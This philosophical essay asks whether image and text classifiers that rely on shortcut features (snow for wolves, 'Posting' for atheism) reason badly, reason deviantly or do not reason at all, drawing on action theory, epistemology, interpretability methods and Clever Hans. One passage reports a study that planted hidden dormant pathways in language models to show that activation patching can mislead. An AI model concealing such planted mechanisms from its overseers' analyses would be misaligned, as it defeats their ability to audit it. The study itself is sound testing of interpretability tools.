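# Whether shortcut-driven model outputs are deviant reasoning or not reasoning at all

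## What is a shortcut case, and what would count as a reason in one?

A shortcut, in machine learning, is a rule that gives a trained model the right answers on familiar data by relying on something that merely accompanies those answers. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes image-recognition networks that label cows correctly on grassland but fail on a cow at the beach, because most of the cows in the training pictures stood on grass. Engineers treat shortcuts as defects to find and remove. Shortcuts also raise a philosophical question, because people say that the model got its answer "for the wrong reason". That may be literally true, in which case the model reasoned badly. It may also be a figure of speech, in which case the model had no reason for its answer. The philosophy of action offers a third possibility, that the model had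 a reason and the reason caused the output, but by a route too irregular to count as reasoning from it.

A much-discussed example is a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained it badly. They wanted to reproduce a common accident of data collection, in which a model learns an unintended correlation in its training pictures, and to test whether people could spot the problem. They hand-picked twenty photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then fitted a logistic regression (a simple statistical model that weighs features and returns a probability) to features of these photographs, taken from an early layer of Inception, a large image-recognition network that Google had already trained. On sixty further images, the classifier predicted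 "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the frame, and "husky" everywhere else, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

The snow came to light through LIME, the explanation method that Ribeiro and colleagues were introducing. LIME needs no access to the inside of a classifier. It divides a photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, makes many copies with a random selection of patches greyed out, and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a linear model g to the results, choosing the weights that minimise the sum, over all the copies, of

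π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where f(z) is the classifier's output for an altered copy, z′ lists the patches still visible in it, and π(z) grows as the copy gets closer to the original, so that near neighbours of the photograph count most. A cap on the number of patches with any weight keeps the result readable. The patches with large positive weights are the explanation: they are the parts of the picture whose presence pushes the output towards "wolf". For a husky that the classifier had labelled a wolf, those patches were snow.

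Ribeiro and colleagues then showed ten of the classifier's predictions, without explanations, to 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct. The other two labelled a wolf without snow "husky" and a husky in snow "wolf". Ten of the 27 students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and twelve mentioned the snow or the background as something it might be using, though they all speculated about other patterns too. After the students had seen the same ten images with LIME's explanations, three still trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the snow. The sample is small, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge. The eight correct predictions matter as much to the philosophical question as the two mistakes, because the presence or absence of snow determined them too. A shortcut case is any case in which a feature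 of this kind determines the output, whether or not the output is correct.

A model can learn a shortcut that nobody planted. Ribeiro and colleagues also examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism", with 94% accuracy on messages held out from training. LIME traced many of its answers to words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3% on ordinary web pages about the two subjects.

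A shortcut feature is an input feature that correlated with the right answer in training but has no bearing on what makes the answer right. A core feature does have a bearing, as the animal's shape does in a wolf classifier. Researchers also call shortcut features spurious features, and call reliance on them Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that got its answers from people's faces. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, gives a formal definition. A task maps input features to target features. Some input features are relevant to solving the task in the intended way, and any correlation between a target and another input feature is spurious. A shortcut appears when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation.

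On this definition, whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the task. The survey's example is a classifier of waterbirds and landbirds. If someone wanted the birds sorted by habitat, the water in the background would be the core feature and the bird's appearance would be the shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

Spurious correlations also differ in where they come from, and this affects what sort of reason a shortcut feature could be. Some hold in the world at large, such as waterbirds being found near water more often than landbirds. Others arise from the way someone collected the data, as with the hand-picked wolf photos. A feature with no bearing on what makes a bird a waterbird can still be evidence that it is one. A birdwatcher who cannot make out a bird's shape and guesses "duck" because it is on a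 lake has a legitimate but weak reason. Snow has little such value in telling wolves from huskies, since people use huskies to pull sleds over it. The wolf classifier is therefore the clearer case, because it is hard to defend its answers by arguing that snow was decent evidence.

A model trained to recognise wolves can learn to rely on snow in the pictures, because any feature that separates the training examples well enough will reduce its errors. In the usual procedure, the model receives examples with their correct labels, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights to reduce its errors on them. The label "wolf" carries no information about what makes something a wolf, so when two features separate the examples equally well, the labels do not favour either. Geirhos and colleagues showed this by training a small network on pictures in which stars always appeared at the top right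 or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The pictures could be sorted by shape, by location, or by a count of white pixels, since the stars were larger. The network learned location, and its performance dropped to random guessing when the test pictures no longer tied location to shape. Which feature a network learns depends on factors other than the labels, including the network's design and, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, how easy each feature is to learn and how noisy it is in the data.

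### Reasons why and reasons for which

Ribeiro and colleagues describe predictions that seem correct but are "made for the wrong reasons". The word "reason" can mean several things, and the experiments establish only one of them.

Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, gives the example of someone who oversleeps and misses a lecture. Her oversleeping is a reason why she missed it, but she did not miss it for that reason, because it was not a consideration she acted upon. If she oversleeps constantly and sees her doctor about it, she does act upon it. In the vocabulary of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing or believing something. Her constant oversleeping counts in favour of seeing a doctor whether or not she ever goes. A motivating reason is a consideration for which someone acts and which she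 takes to favour the act. The oversleeping becomes her motivating reason if she books the appointment because of it. It was a merely explanatory reason for the missed lecture, since it explains what happened but was not anyone's ground for it.

These distinctions come from work on action, and a classifier's label looks more like a judgement, but they apply easily enough to judgements too. Two passengers might believe that their train is late, one because of what she read on the departures board and the other because he is in a gloomy mood and expects the worst. His mood explains his belief, but it is not his ground for holding it.

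Motivating reasons can be bad ones. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful, but she has not. Some philosophers conclude that he acted for a reason that was false. Others hold that he had no reason, only an apparent one that he treated as a reason. If snow is the classifier's reason, it is bad in a different way, because the snow in the photograph is real but does not support the answer.

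Most accounts also hold that a consideration can motivate only someone who has it, in the sense of believing it or, on stricter views, knowing it. The snow clearly explains the classifier's output, but it is much less obvious that the classifier has the fact that there is snow in anything like this sense.

Sandis also asks whether a robot can act in the light of considerations that it takes to favour its course of action. How people programmed the robot is the structuring cause of its behaviour, and its surroundings provide the triggering cause. For the wolf classifier, the structuring cause is training on the twenty photographs, and the triggering cause is the snow in a new photograph. Both are among the reasons why the machine behaves as it does, but a complete account of them could still leave Sandis's question open. LIME's result leaves it open too, because greying out patches only reveals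 what the output depends on. The missed lecture also depended on the oversleeping, but the oversleeping was not a consideration taken to favour missing it.

### Davidson's "because"

The most widely accepted account of the reason for which someone acts descends from the philosopher Donald Davidson. He argued in 1963 that a reason for acting consists of a desire, or some similar attitude in favour, and a belief that the action would satisfy it, and that this pair must also cause the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* illustrates the argument with Larry, who goes to Gus the barber. Larry wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, and believes he can get both there. Either desire, paired with its belief, would make sense of the trip, but Larry went for the haircut. The soda was an unused reason, one that he had but that played no part in his going. Speaks (2004), in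 *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, quotes Davidson's argument that showing an action was reasonable in the light of someone's attitudes leaves out that "the agent performed the action because he had the reason". Davidson could see no good way to understand that "because" except as causal.

On this theory, to act for a reason is to have it and to act because of it. Some philosophers accept both parts but deny that the "because" is causal. They would say Mary ate asparagus because it was healthy, not because it was delicious, if she would still have eaten it had it not been delicious but would not have eaten it had it been unhealthy. The two views differ little on the wolf classifier, since the snow caused its output and the output would have been different without the snow. The harder problem is that a person can have a reason that causes exactly the action it supports and still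 not have acted for that reason.

Davidson himself published the counterexample in 1973. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be free of the weight and danger, and he knows that relaxing his grip would free him. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief make sense of letting go, and they cause it, but he never chose to let go and did not do so intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, in which a reason causes the very thing it supports, but not in the way required for the person to have done that thing for that reason.

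The obvious repair is to say that the reason must cause the action "in the right way". It is hard to spell out what the right way is, and Davidson gave up trying. In *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), he notes that his later conclusion contradicts "an optimistic footnote" of 1963, in which he had looked forward to a full set of sufficient conditions. Keil defends this pessimism in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, and many other philosophers have tried to prove it wrong.

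Keil sorts the examples by where the causal chain goes astray. In another example, a man shoots at his intended victim and misses, but the noise startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. There the chain goes astray after the man has acted, since he intentionally pulled the trigger. With the climber, it goes astray between his state of mind and the movement of his hands, so he performed no action at all. Neither pattern fits a classifier, which has no bodily movements to control and whose work ends when it produces a label. In philosophers' standard story of action, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a desire and a belief cause an intention, and the intention causes the movement. Any deviance in a shortcut case would have to lie in the earlier link, between the reasons and the resulting decision or judgement.

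People can go wrong there too. Suppose a juror hears strong evidence that the accused is guilty. The details enrage her so much that she would convict anybody, and she votes to convict. The evidence supports her verdict and caused it, but she did not base her verdict on it.

A classifier that labels a husky "wolf" because of the snow would be in the juror's position if it had a reason that supported the answer "wolf" but produced that answer by the wrong path. It is hard to say what that reason could be. The classifier may instead resemble someone who takes every person in a white coat for a doctor. That person reasons from the coat to the judgement in the ordinary way, but the coat is a poor ground for it. Or the snow may cause the label without being the classifier's reason for it, just as oversleeping can cause someone to miss a lecture without being their reason for missing it. In that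 case the output is a product of non-rational causation, and no reasoning took place.

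## What would have to be true for a shortcut case to be deviant?

A classifier's output would be deviant in the way the enraged juror's verdict was if three conditions held:

1. The classifier has a reason, R, for the output.
2. R is one of the causes of the output.
3. R causes the output by the wrong path, so that the classifier does not produce the output for that reason.

If the classifier has no reason for its output, condition 1 fails and the output is a product of non-rational causation. If it has a reason R that does not help cause the output, condition 2 fails and R is unused. If R causes the output by the ordinary path, condition 3 fails and the classifier has reasoned from R, which is a bad reason if R is the snow.

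Finding a reason that a model did not use leaves open what did produce its output. Turri, in *Believing For a Reason*, imagines a juror who has followed the trial closely and has excellent grounds for thinking the defendant guilty, but disregards them and believes it because a coin came up heads. She believes for a bad reason while having a good one she does not use. Ye, in *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, describes Barry, a student whose work so far is strong evidence that he will get an A, but who believes he will get one because he hopes so. Barry also does not use his evidence, but his hope is a much less plausible candidate for the ground of his belief than the coin toss is for the juror's. A network that detected the wolf's shape without using it could resemble either of them.

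### Four wolf classifiers

Four hypothetical classifiers each label a photograph of a wolf or husky "wolf" if there is snow and "husky" if there is not. A classifier "registers" a feature only in the sense that one of its internal states varies reliably with that feature. The table describes what happens in each classifier when it correctly labels a wolf in snow.

| Classifier | What happens inside it | Has a reason for "wolf"? | Does that reason cause the output? | By the wrong path? | Diagnosis |
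|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow as ground | It registers the snow and labels the animal "wolf" on that ground | Yes, the snow | Yes | No | Bad reason |
| Idle shape | It registers the wolf's shape, but only the snow moves the output | Yes, the shape | No | Does not arise | Unused reason |
| Jolt | Registering the shape sets off a surge of activity, which tips the snow-sensitive units past a threshold and so fixes the output | Yes, the shape | Yes | Yes | Deviant causal chain |
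| No ground | Light patches raise the score for "wolf", and nothing in the classifier is a ground | No | Does not arise | Does not arise | Non-rational causation |

The surge in the jolt classifier is an irrelevant by-product. A husky's shape would set off the same surge, and on grass the surge has no effect because the snow-sensitive units are too far below their threshold, so the classifier's labels still follow the snow.

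The table would look different for the well-known mistake of classifying a husky in snow as a "wolf". The husky's shape is a reason to answer "husky", so the idle-shape and jolt classifiers have no shape-based reason to answer "wolf". A deviant chain has to lead from a reason to what that reason supports. Unless the classifier also misregistered the husky's shape as a wolf's, only its correct answers could be deviant in this way.

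Researchers can test what drives an output by activation patching. They run a network on one photograph and save part of its internal state. They run it again on a second photograph, overwrite the corresponding part of the state with the saved values, and see whether the output changes. Suppose the second photograph shows a wolf in snow, and the researchers replace the state that registers the wolf's shape with one that registers a husky's. Both the idle-shape and the jolt classifier still answer "wolf". If the researchers instead suppress the shape state, the idle-shape classifier still answers "wolf", but the jolt classifier loses its surge and changes its answer, because its output depends on registering some shape but not on which one.

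Keil discusses a similar test from the philosophers Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop. The test is whether the behaviour would have differed correspondingly if the agent had intended something else. Davidson's climber fails it, since any equally unnerving thought would have loosened his grip. The enraged juror fails a version of it too, because in her state she would have convicted anyone.

Patching internal states cannot distinguish a classifier whose ground for its output is snow from one that has no ground. Replacing the state that registers snow changes the output of both, and the two could match in every connection. They may be the same network described in two ways. Choosing between the descriptions requires a theory of what makes an internal state a reason, although such a theory might imply something further to test for.

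Patching can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a network with three hidden units. The first carries the input through to the output, the second varies with the input but is not connected to the output, and the third is connected to the output but normally stays dormant. Researchers often patch a direction, meaning a particular combination of units, instead of a whole state. If they patch the direction that combines the second and third units, they write the second unit's variation into the third, and the output changes just as if they had patched the first. A researcher who patched a "shape" direction in the idle-shape classifier could activate an unused path in the same way and wrongly conclude that the shape had already been causing the output.

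The problem arises in large networks too. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in language models and kept these pathways inactive on every benchmark prompt. They then used distributed alignment search, a method that optimises which direction to patch. On a task about gender, where the planted pathways were visible in the activity of individual units, 81% to 100% of the method's successes worked mainly through those pathways.

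Patching the whole state leaves dormant parts dormant, so one safeguard is to compare its effect with the effect of patching a direction at the same place. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites an experiment in which patching a misleading direction reduced the gap between a model's scores for two answers by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer widened it by 8%. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) also recommends reporting how far an intervention pushes a network's states from their natural range, and repeating the intervention in different contexts. For the wolf classifiers, the safest comparison would use two natural photographs with the same snow and different animals.

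The classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues trained fits neither the idle-shape nor the jolt diagnosis well. Its features come from an early stage of Inception that mostly responds to small local patterns such as edges and patches of colour, so they probably don't register a wolf's shape at all. The classifier computes the label from a weighted sum of these features, with no intermediate step at which a surge could occur. The classifier's answers therefore come from a bad reason or from no reason. More diagnoses are possible for deeper networks, and experimenters have found some networks that hold core features without using them.

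### Evidence that causes a belief without grounding it

Epistemologists face the same problem about beliefs. They call the relation between a belief and a reason "for which the belief is held" the "basing relation" (*The Epistemic Basing Relation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Most think the reason must cause the belief, and most accept that causing it is not enough.

Ye gives a case in which the evidence is good. Someone thinks that the room is hot and that this supports the conclusion that he is perspiring. The two thoughts excite him, the excitement makes him perspire, and he feels the sweat and comes to believe that he is perspiring. The heat is evidence for this belief, and his thought about the heat helped to cause it. But he believes it because he feels the sweat, not because he inferred it from the heat.

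Turri's solution is that a reason is your reason for a belief if and only if its causing the belief manifests at least some of your cognitive traits. A cognitive trait is a disposition or habit of forming or keeping beliefs in certain circumstances, such as trusting what other people say or reasoning in a familiar pattern. Turri explains "manifests" with examples instead of defining it. When a microwave boils a cup of water, the boiling manifests the microwave's power to boil water. If the microwave's wiring catches fire and the fire boils the water, the microwave still helped to cause the boiling, but the boiling does not manifest that power. Similarly, the perspiring man may well have a habit of inferring such things from the heat, but that habit did not produce this belief. A trait did operate at the last step, when he trusted what he felt on his skin, but Turri requires the whole causal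 relation between reason and belief to manifest a trait.

Turri sketches an extension of this idea to machines. A machine produces a result non-deviantly if, in doing so, it manifests one of the features that enable it to produce results of that type in a normal environment. If a coffee machine malfunctions and starts a fire that happens to brew a perfect pot, the machine deserves no credit for the coffee. Shortcuts look very different from this malfunction. The wolf classifier's sensitivity to snow is a stable product of training, and it is what enables the classifier to label pictures correctly when they are like the training pictures.

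A defender of the deviant view could reply that a wolf classifier's normal environment is the whole world, where snow is a poor guide to species, so its correct answers would be lucky, as in the coffee case. But that kind of luck would only mean that the classifier deserves no credit for its answers, not that it had a reason that caused them by the wrong path.

Ye's objection to Turri bears on the jolt classifier. Joe always runs when he believes he is late for class, and whenever he runs he believes that he is running. So he has a stable disposition to believe that he is running when he believes that he is late, but his lateness is not his ground for believing that he is running. Turri might answer that this disposition is not a cognitive one, since it works through Joe's legs. Ye replies that ordinary inference also works through physical events, in the brain. If the jolt classifier's surge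 were a freak event, Turri's test would correctly count the chain as deviant. If training had made the surge a regular part of how the network works, the test would face the same problem as in Joe's case, and Turri's answer about legs would not be available, because the whole process takes place inside the network. Swapping the content is a better test in both cases. If Joe had been running from a dog, he would have formed the same belief about running, just as a husky's shape would have set off the same surge.

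Kevin McCain proposes that only a belief's direct causes count as its grounds. This excludes the heat of the room, which causes the belief only through the excitement and the sweat. But the rule would be awkward for networks, which pass everything through a series of layers. Only the last layer's state directly causes the output, so the earlier layers' representations of the shape and the snow could never be grounds. Ye concludes instead from the deviant cases that it matters why a reason causes a belief, not by what route. On Ye's view, the reason must cause the belief because the believer takes it to support the belief.

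### The case for calling shortcuts deviant

The best argument for deviance is that the model aims to give correct labels and this aim helps to cause its output, but the shortcut diverts the process so that the output no longer depends on what makes a label correct. When the answer is correct, the aim would then have brought about its own fulfilment in the wrong way. This argument has the advantage of applying even to a classifier that never registers the wolf's shape, because R is now the aim.

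A trained classifier probably has no such aim. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that a system has goals only if its outputs have been shaped by learning to produce them for the sake of their consequences. AlexNet, a network trained to sort images into 1,000 categories, could not learn in this way, because it learned from labelled examples and its answers did not affect which image came next. DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games from changes in the score, could learn to value a move that earned no points at once but led to positions where points were available. AlexNet does have the function of classifying images, but something can have a function without having goals, as a heart does.

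The argument might survive if it appealed to the classifier's function instead of an aim. According to Butlin, when learning preserves a feature of a system because of its effects, producing those effects becomes the feature's function. Training preserved the wolf classifier's sensitivity to snow because it produced correct labels on twenty photographs. When snow in a new photograph leads to a correct label, the sensitivity is doing what training preserved it for, so the route is not deviant. If the snow leads to a wrong label, the sensitivity has failed to perform its function, which is different from performing it by a deviant route.

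Butlin's account of goals is open to dispute. He acknowledges that AlexNet would count as an agent under an influential theory by Fred Dretske, though he considers that theory too permissive. His argument also leaves open whether systems trained by reinforcement learning, such as DQN, could follow shortcuts in pursuit of real goals. So it is worth supposing that the wolf classifier does aim at correct labels. The natural interpretation is then that it also falsely believes that snow is a reliable way to identify wolves.

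Acting on a false belief about means is normally a mistake, not a case of deviance. A traveller who turns left because she wrongly believes the station is that way still acts for a reason, and the reason leads to her action in the ordinary way. Her failure to arrive does not make the causal chain deviant either. Keil distinguishes three outcomes when something unforeseen interferes with an action: the agent fails, adjusts and succeeds, or gets the desired result in a way she neither planned nor foresaw. Only the third is a deviant causal chain. If a classifier aims at correct labels and calls a husky a wolf, its error is a failure of the first kind.

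A shortcut-driven model's correct answers are harder to dismiss, because people sometimes succeed through a mistake. Mele (1987), in *Intentional Action and Wayward Causal Chains*, describes Fred, who is taking a multiple-choice test and circles letters on the question sheet, meaning to copy them to the answer sheet later. He is confident that the answer to question 45 is the word "bee", which is printed next to the letter "a", but his pencil slips and he circles "b". By luck, "b" is correct. When he later copies it, he gives the right answer, as he intends to, but Mele judges that he does not do so intentionally, because it is "too accidental". The slip happened before Fred formed the intention to fill in "b", so it lies neither between that intention and his movement nor between the movement and its result.

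Adams (1989), in *Tertiary Waywardness Tamed*, accepts this verdict but denies that Fred's false belief explains it. Adams holds that an intentional action needs a feedback loop, in which the agent compares what he is doing with what he intends and corrects any errors. Fred confused the word "bee" with the letter "b", so he received the false information that he had circled what he meant to circle. That broke the loop, and he lost control of whether his answer was right.

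The wolf classifier's correct answers resemble Fred's in that what produces them has nothing to do with what makes them correct. But Fred slipped while following a procedure that would normally have worked as he intended. The classifier has no other procedure to slip from, and it keeps getting the right answer as long as snow and wolves appear together. After training, it also has no feedback loop that could break, because it doesn't compare the labels it outputs with anything. The loop during training worked properly, because the labels on the twenty photographs were true and the algorithm used them to reduce errors.

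Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, also traces the force of the deviant examples to a loss of control. He borrows Harry Frankfurt's example of a driver coasting downhill, who is guiding the car even if she never touches the controls, because she is ready and able to intervene. An ordinary classifier is never ready to intervene in this way, so it cannot lose this kind of control. One could fairly object that such control belongs to action, and that the enraged juror goes wrong in forming her judgement, before there is any movement to guide. Anyone who objects this way still has to say what ordinary path the shortcut departs from.

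### Departing from the design and departing from the reason

Engineers who describe a shortcut as a deviation usually mean that it departs from the solution they intended. Geirhos and colleagues describe shortcuts in much this way, as revealing a mismatch between the intended solution and the learned one. They compare shortcuts to surface learning in schools. Bob learns a chapter about Hannibal by rote and does well in an exam that asks how many elephants Hannibal had. Alice, who has spent weeks immersed in the subject, finds the same exam difficult. Bob has not learned history in the way his teachers hoped. But if he gives the right number because he remembers reading it, he has a good ground for his answer, and the way he reached it is not deviant.

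In this sense, whether a classifier is deviant can depend on facts that don't affect how it works. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted their wolf classifier to rely on snow, so it did what they intended. If they had assembled the same twenty photographs by accident, the same training could have produced an identical classifier that departed from their intentions. Causal waywardness, by contrast, concerns how a reason leads to what it supports.

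A wayward chain must also depart from something, and Keil rejects two answers to what that is. The first is the normal course of nature, but there are no right or wrong ways of bringing things about in nature. Keil compares the side effects of a medicine, which differ from its main effect only in being unwanted. The second is the agent's plan, but strictly speaking this fails too. The gunman whose shot startled the wild pigs had not noticed them, so he had no plan about them that could be contradicted. Every action has countless details that its plan did not specify, and most of them do not matter. Keil likens plans to novels, which also leave details unspecified. If Flaubert does not say whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, there is no fact about it, whereas a real person either has one or does not.

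Keil holds that a causal chain is deviant if it departs from the course of events that would have matched the agent's intention, as the agent specifies that intention afterwards. The gunman can say "I didn't mean to do it like that" only after the pigs have trampled his victim. To keep such statements from being arbitrary, Keil adopts Christoph Lumer's test of whether the agent would have acted differently if he had known about the complication. A footballer whose shot deflects slightly off the goalkeeper and still goes in would not have acted differently, so he scored intentionally.

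The wolf classifier has no intention that could be specified afterwards, and there is no fact about what it would have done differently if it had known about the snow. Keil's account is about action and does not apply neatly to judgements, since jurors do not usually form intentions about how their evidence will convince them. It could be adapted to say that the enraged juror's verdict is deviant because, if she understood how she had reached it, she would not accept that her evidence should have convinced her in that way. But the adapted account would still require a reasoner who could look back at how they reached a judgement and reject that way of reaching it.

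A standard for deviance that does not depend on intentions could require a malfunction. Keil reports that David Armstrong compared deviant cases to a computer whose internal processes have become disorganised, so that one state no longer leads to another by standard computing. Keil objects that nothing malfunctions in the climber's deliberation. Even if Armstrong were right, a shortcut would not qualify as deviant, because when snow determines the label, the network multiplies and adds exactly as it does for any other photograph, using its trained weights.

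Keil's standard does fit researchers who build by accident the kind of classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues built on purpose. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers for the newsgroup messages that would not work on other texts. These researchers wanted programs that sorted the messages correctly, and the programs did so, but partly by using words such as "Posting". Had the researchers known, they would presumably have gone about it differently, as Lumer's test requires. The chain from their intention to the program's success is therefore wayward, and equally so whether the program had the word "Posting" as its reason or had no reason at all.

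## Did Clever Hans tap for a reason, or from habit?

The phrase "Clever Hans behaviour" comes from a horse that belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin. After four years of lessons with wooden pins and a counting frame, Hans seemed able to add, work out fractions, read, and identify musical notes. He gave most of his answers by tapping with his right forefoot. He answered strangers even when von Osten was away, which made trickery seem unlikely, and in 1904 a commission that included a circus manager found no sign of it. The psychologist Carl Stumpf then led a longer investigation. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst (1911) describes the experiments he carried out for that investigation.

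### The questioner's head

Pfungst first checked whether Hans could answer when nobody else knew the answer. Von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear, Pfungst whispered another, and they asked Hans for the sum. Neither man knew the other's number. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. The men repeated each problem once they knew the answer, and Hans got 29 of 31 right. With numerals on cards, Hans was right 98% of the time when the questioner knew the number and 8% of the time when nobody did.

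Hans therefore depended on something that the questioner did. He answered just as well when the questioner said nothing, so the cue was not a sound. Pfungst then fitted him with large blinders. Hans gave two right answers in the 35 trials in which he certainly could not see the questioner, while 89% of his answers were right in the 56 trials in which he could. He was accurate with a questioner up to three and a half metres away, did much worse beyond that, and got nothing right past four and a half metres. Von Osten was the questioner in most of these trials and thought they were testing the horse's hearing.

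Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the number they expected, they gave a tiny upward jerk of the head, and he stopped. The questioners did not know they were doing this. They did not have to face the horse, since he responded equally well to the movement of a head seen from behind.

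Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements deliberately. When he lowered his head, Hans started tapping in 29 of 30 trials, whether or not Pfungst had asked a question. Hans also started tapping when Pfungst stooped to write a note. If Pfungst asked for 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20. Thrusting a hand into the pocket that held the carrots did not stop him. Pfungst was testing that movement as a possible stop signal, so the result does not mean Hans was indifferent to carrots.

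Spectators had sometimes seen Hans begin an extra tap and draw his hoof back, as if he had caught himself making a mistake. Pfungst could produce this at will by jerking his head just after the hoof had left the ground. He concluded that Hans never knew in advance which tap would be the last.

The sum was therefore not Hans's reason for stopping where he did. If he had worked out that three and four make seven, he would have had a reason to stop after seven taps, but he tapped fourteen times if the questioner stayed bent that long. The trials with unknown answers do not rule out that he had a sum in mind. The questioner was still leaning and straightening, so Hans might have worked out the sum but followed those movements instead. The trials with blinders are better evidence because they removed the signal. Hans then had every incentive to use whatever else he knew, yet he could not even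 tap a number that the questioner had just asked for.

The head movement made Hans stop, but it may not have been his reason for stopping. If it was his reason, it may have been a good one. The questioner's head has no bearing on what three and four make, but Hans got carrots for stopping when the head went up, so the movement was the best guide available to getting them. If he stopped in order to get a carrot, he acted sensibly, and the only mistake was von Osten's. If the movement merely triggered the stop, as a tap below the knee triggers a kick, Hans had no reason for stopping.

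Pfungst's account of the horse's mind does not settle whether Hans tapped for a reason or from habit. He explained the whole performance by association. The pins, balls and spoken words kept changing during the lessons, and the only constant before each reward was the upward movement of von Osten's body. In his conclusion, Pfungst writes that desire for food was "the only effective spring to action". But earlier in the book he says that this desire did not have to operate every time, since the tapping might follow "mechanically as a matter of habit". He did not think this made animals machines. He believed that they probably have mental images and feelings and learn from experience, and he left open whether the animals closest to humans have traces of conceptual thought.

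### How experimenters tell a habit from a goal-directed action

Animal psychologists can now separate the two possibilities that Pfungst conflated. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) distinguishes goal-directed actions from habits. An animal performs a goal-directed action because it remembers the goal and values it. A habit is a well-practised response that a cue or a familiar situation triggers without the animal having the goal in mind. A hungry rat that presses a lever that delivers food could be doing either. It may have learned that pressing produces pellets, or the pellets may only have strengthened a link between the sight of the lever and the movement.

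The standard test is outcome devaluation. The experimenter makes the reward unattractive on a separate occasion, then checks whether the animal still performs the response that used to earn it. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them a second kind that did not depend on pressing. They then conditioned an aversion to the earned food in half the rats and to the free food in the others. Experimenters usually create such an aversion by making an animal ill after it eats. When all the rats had access to the lever again, pressing it produced nothing, and the rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less.

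Several details support the conclusion that the rats had been pressing for the food. All of them had acquired an aversion to something, so a general effect of illness cannot explain the difference, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. No food arrived during the final test, so the rats could not learn then that pressing now led to something nasty. They must have combined what they had learned about the lever with what they had separately learned about the food. An aversion to the food would not have affected a bare link between the lever and the movement.

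Other rats do keep pressing for food they would refuse to eat, typically after long training, but the amount of training is not the only influence. Bouton and his colleagues trained rats to press during a 30-second tone. Rats that could earn food in every tone formed a habit, whereas pressing stayed goal-directed in rats that could earn it in only half the tones. In an earlier experiment with the less predictable arrangement, pressing was still goal-directed after more than a thousand rewards, although about 360 can be enough to create a habit when rats have continuous access to the lever. Bouton proposes that animals pay less attention to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable.

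Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, defend a stricter requirement that they first proposed in 1990. An animal's action warrants an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires only if experiments show that it results from the rational interaction of a desire for some outcome and a belief that the action will bring it about. An experimenter can test for the desire by devaluing the outcome, and for the belief by changing what the action leads to.

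Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned that a small visual stimulus signalled food, and pecked at it. The experimenters then changed the rule so that a peck cancelled the food. The pigeon pecked, got nothing, and gradually stopped. Once it stopped, food followed the stimulus again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in forty trials. If it had pecked because it believed that pecking brought food, getting food without pecking should not have made it start again. The pigeon seems to have pecked at the stimulus simply because it signalled food.

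An animal can also fail such a test without acting from habit. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of rats that have learned to work for sugar solution while hungry. If an experimenter then makes them thirsty instead, their desire for the solution, and with it their behaviour, changes only if they have previously tasted it while thirsty. Without that experience, they could seem to act from habit when they merely do not know how good the solution would be.

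### What the test would have shown about Hans

A devaluation test could have helped show whether Hans tapped for carrots or from habit, but nobody ran one. An experimenter would have fed him carrots away from his lessons and made him ill afterwards, until he refused them. A questioner would then have leaned forward and straightened up as usual, without giving him anything. If Hans had tapped less than a horse with an aversion to some other food, that would have shown he had been tapping for carrots. If he had tapped as readily as before, that would have been evidence of a habit.

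Hans's years of practice make habit a reasonable guess, but Bouton's results show that it is only a guess. Some of Hans's behaviour suggests that he had a goal. He struggled to see round the blinders, and when Pfungst once stood further back than usual, Hans moved backwards until he had his accustomed view of him. A fixed response to head movements does not explain why he would move to see the head. But looking for the questioner could also have become a habit.

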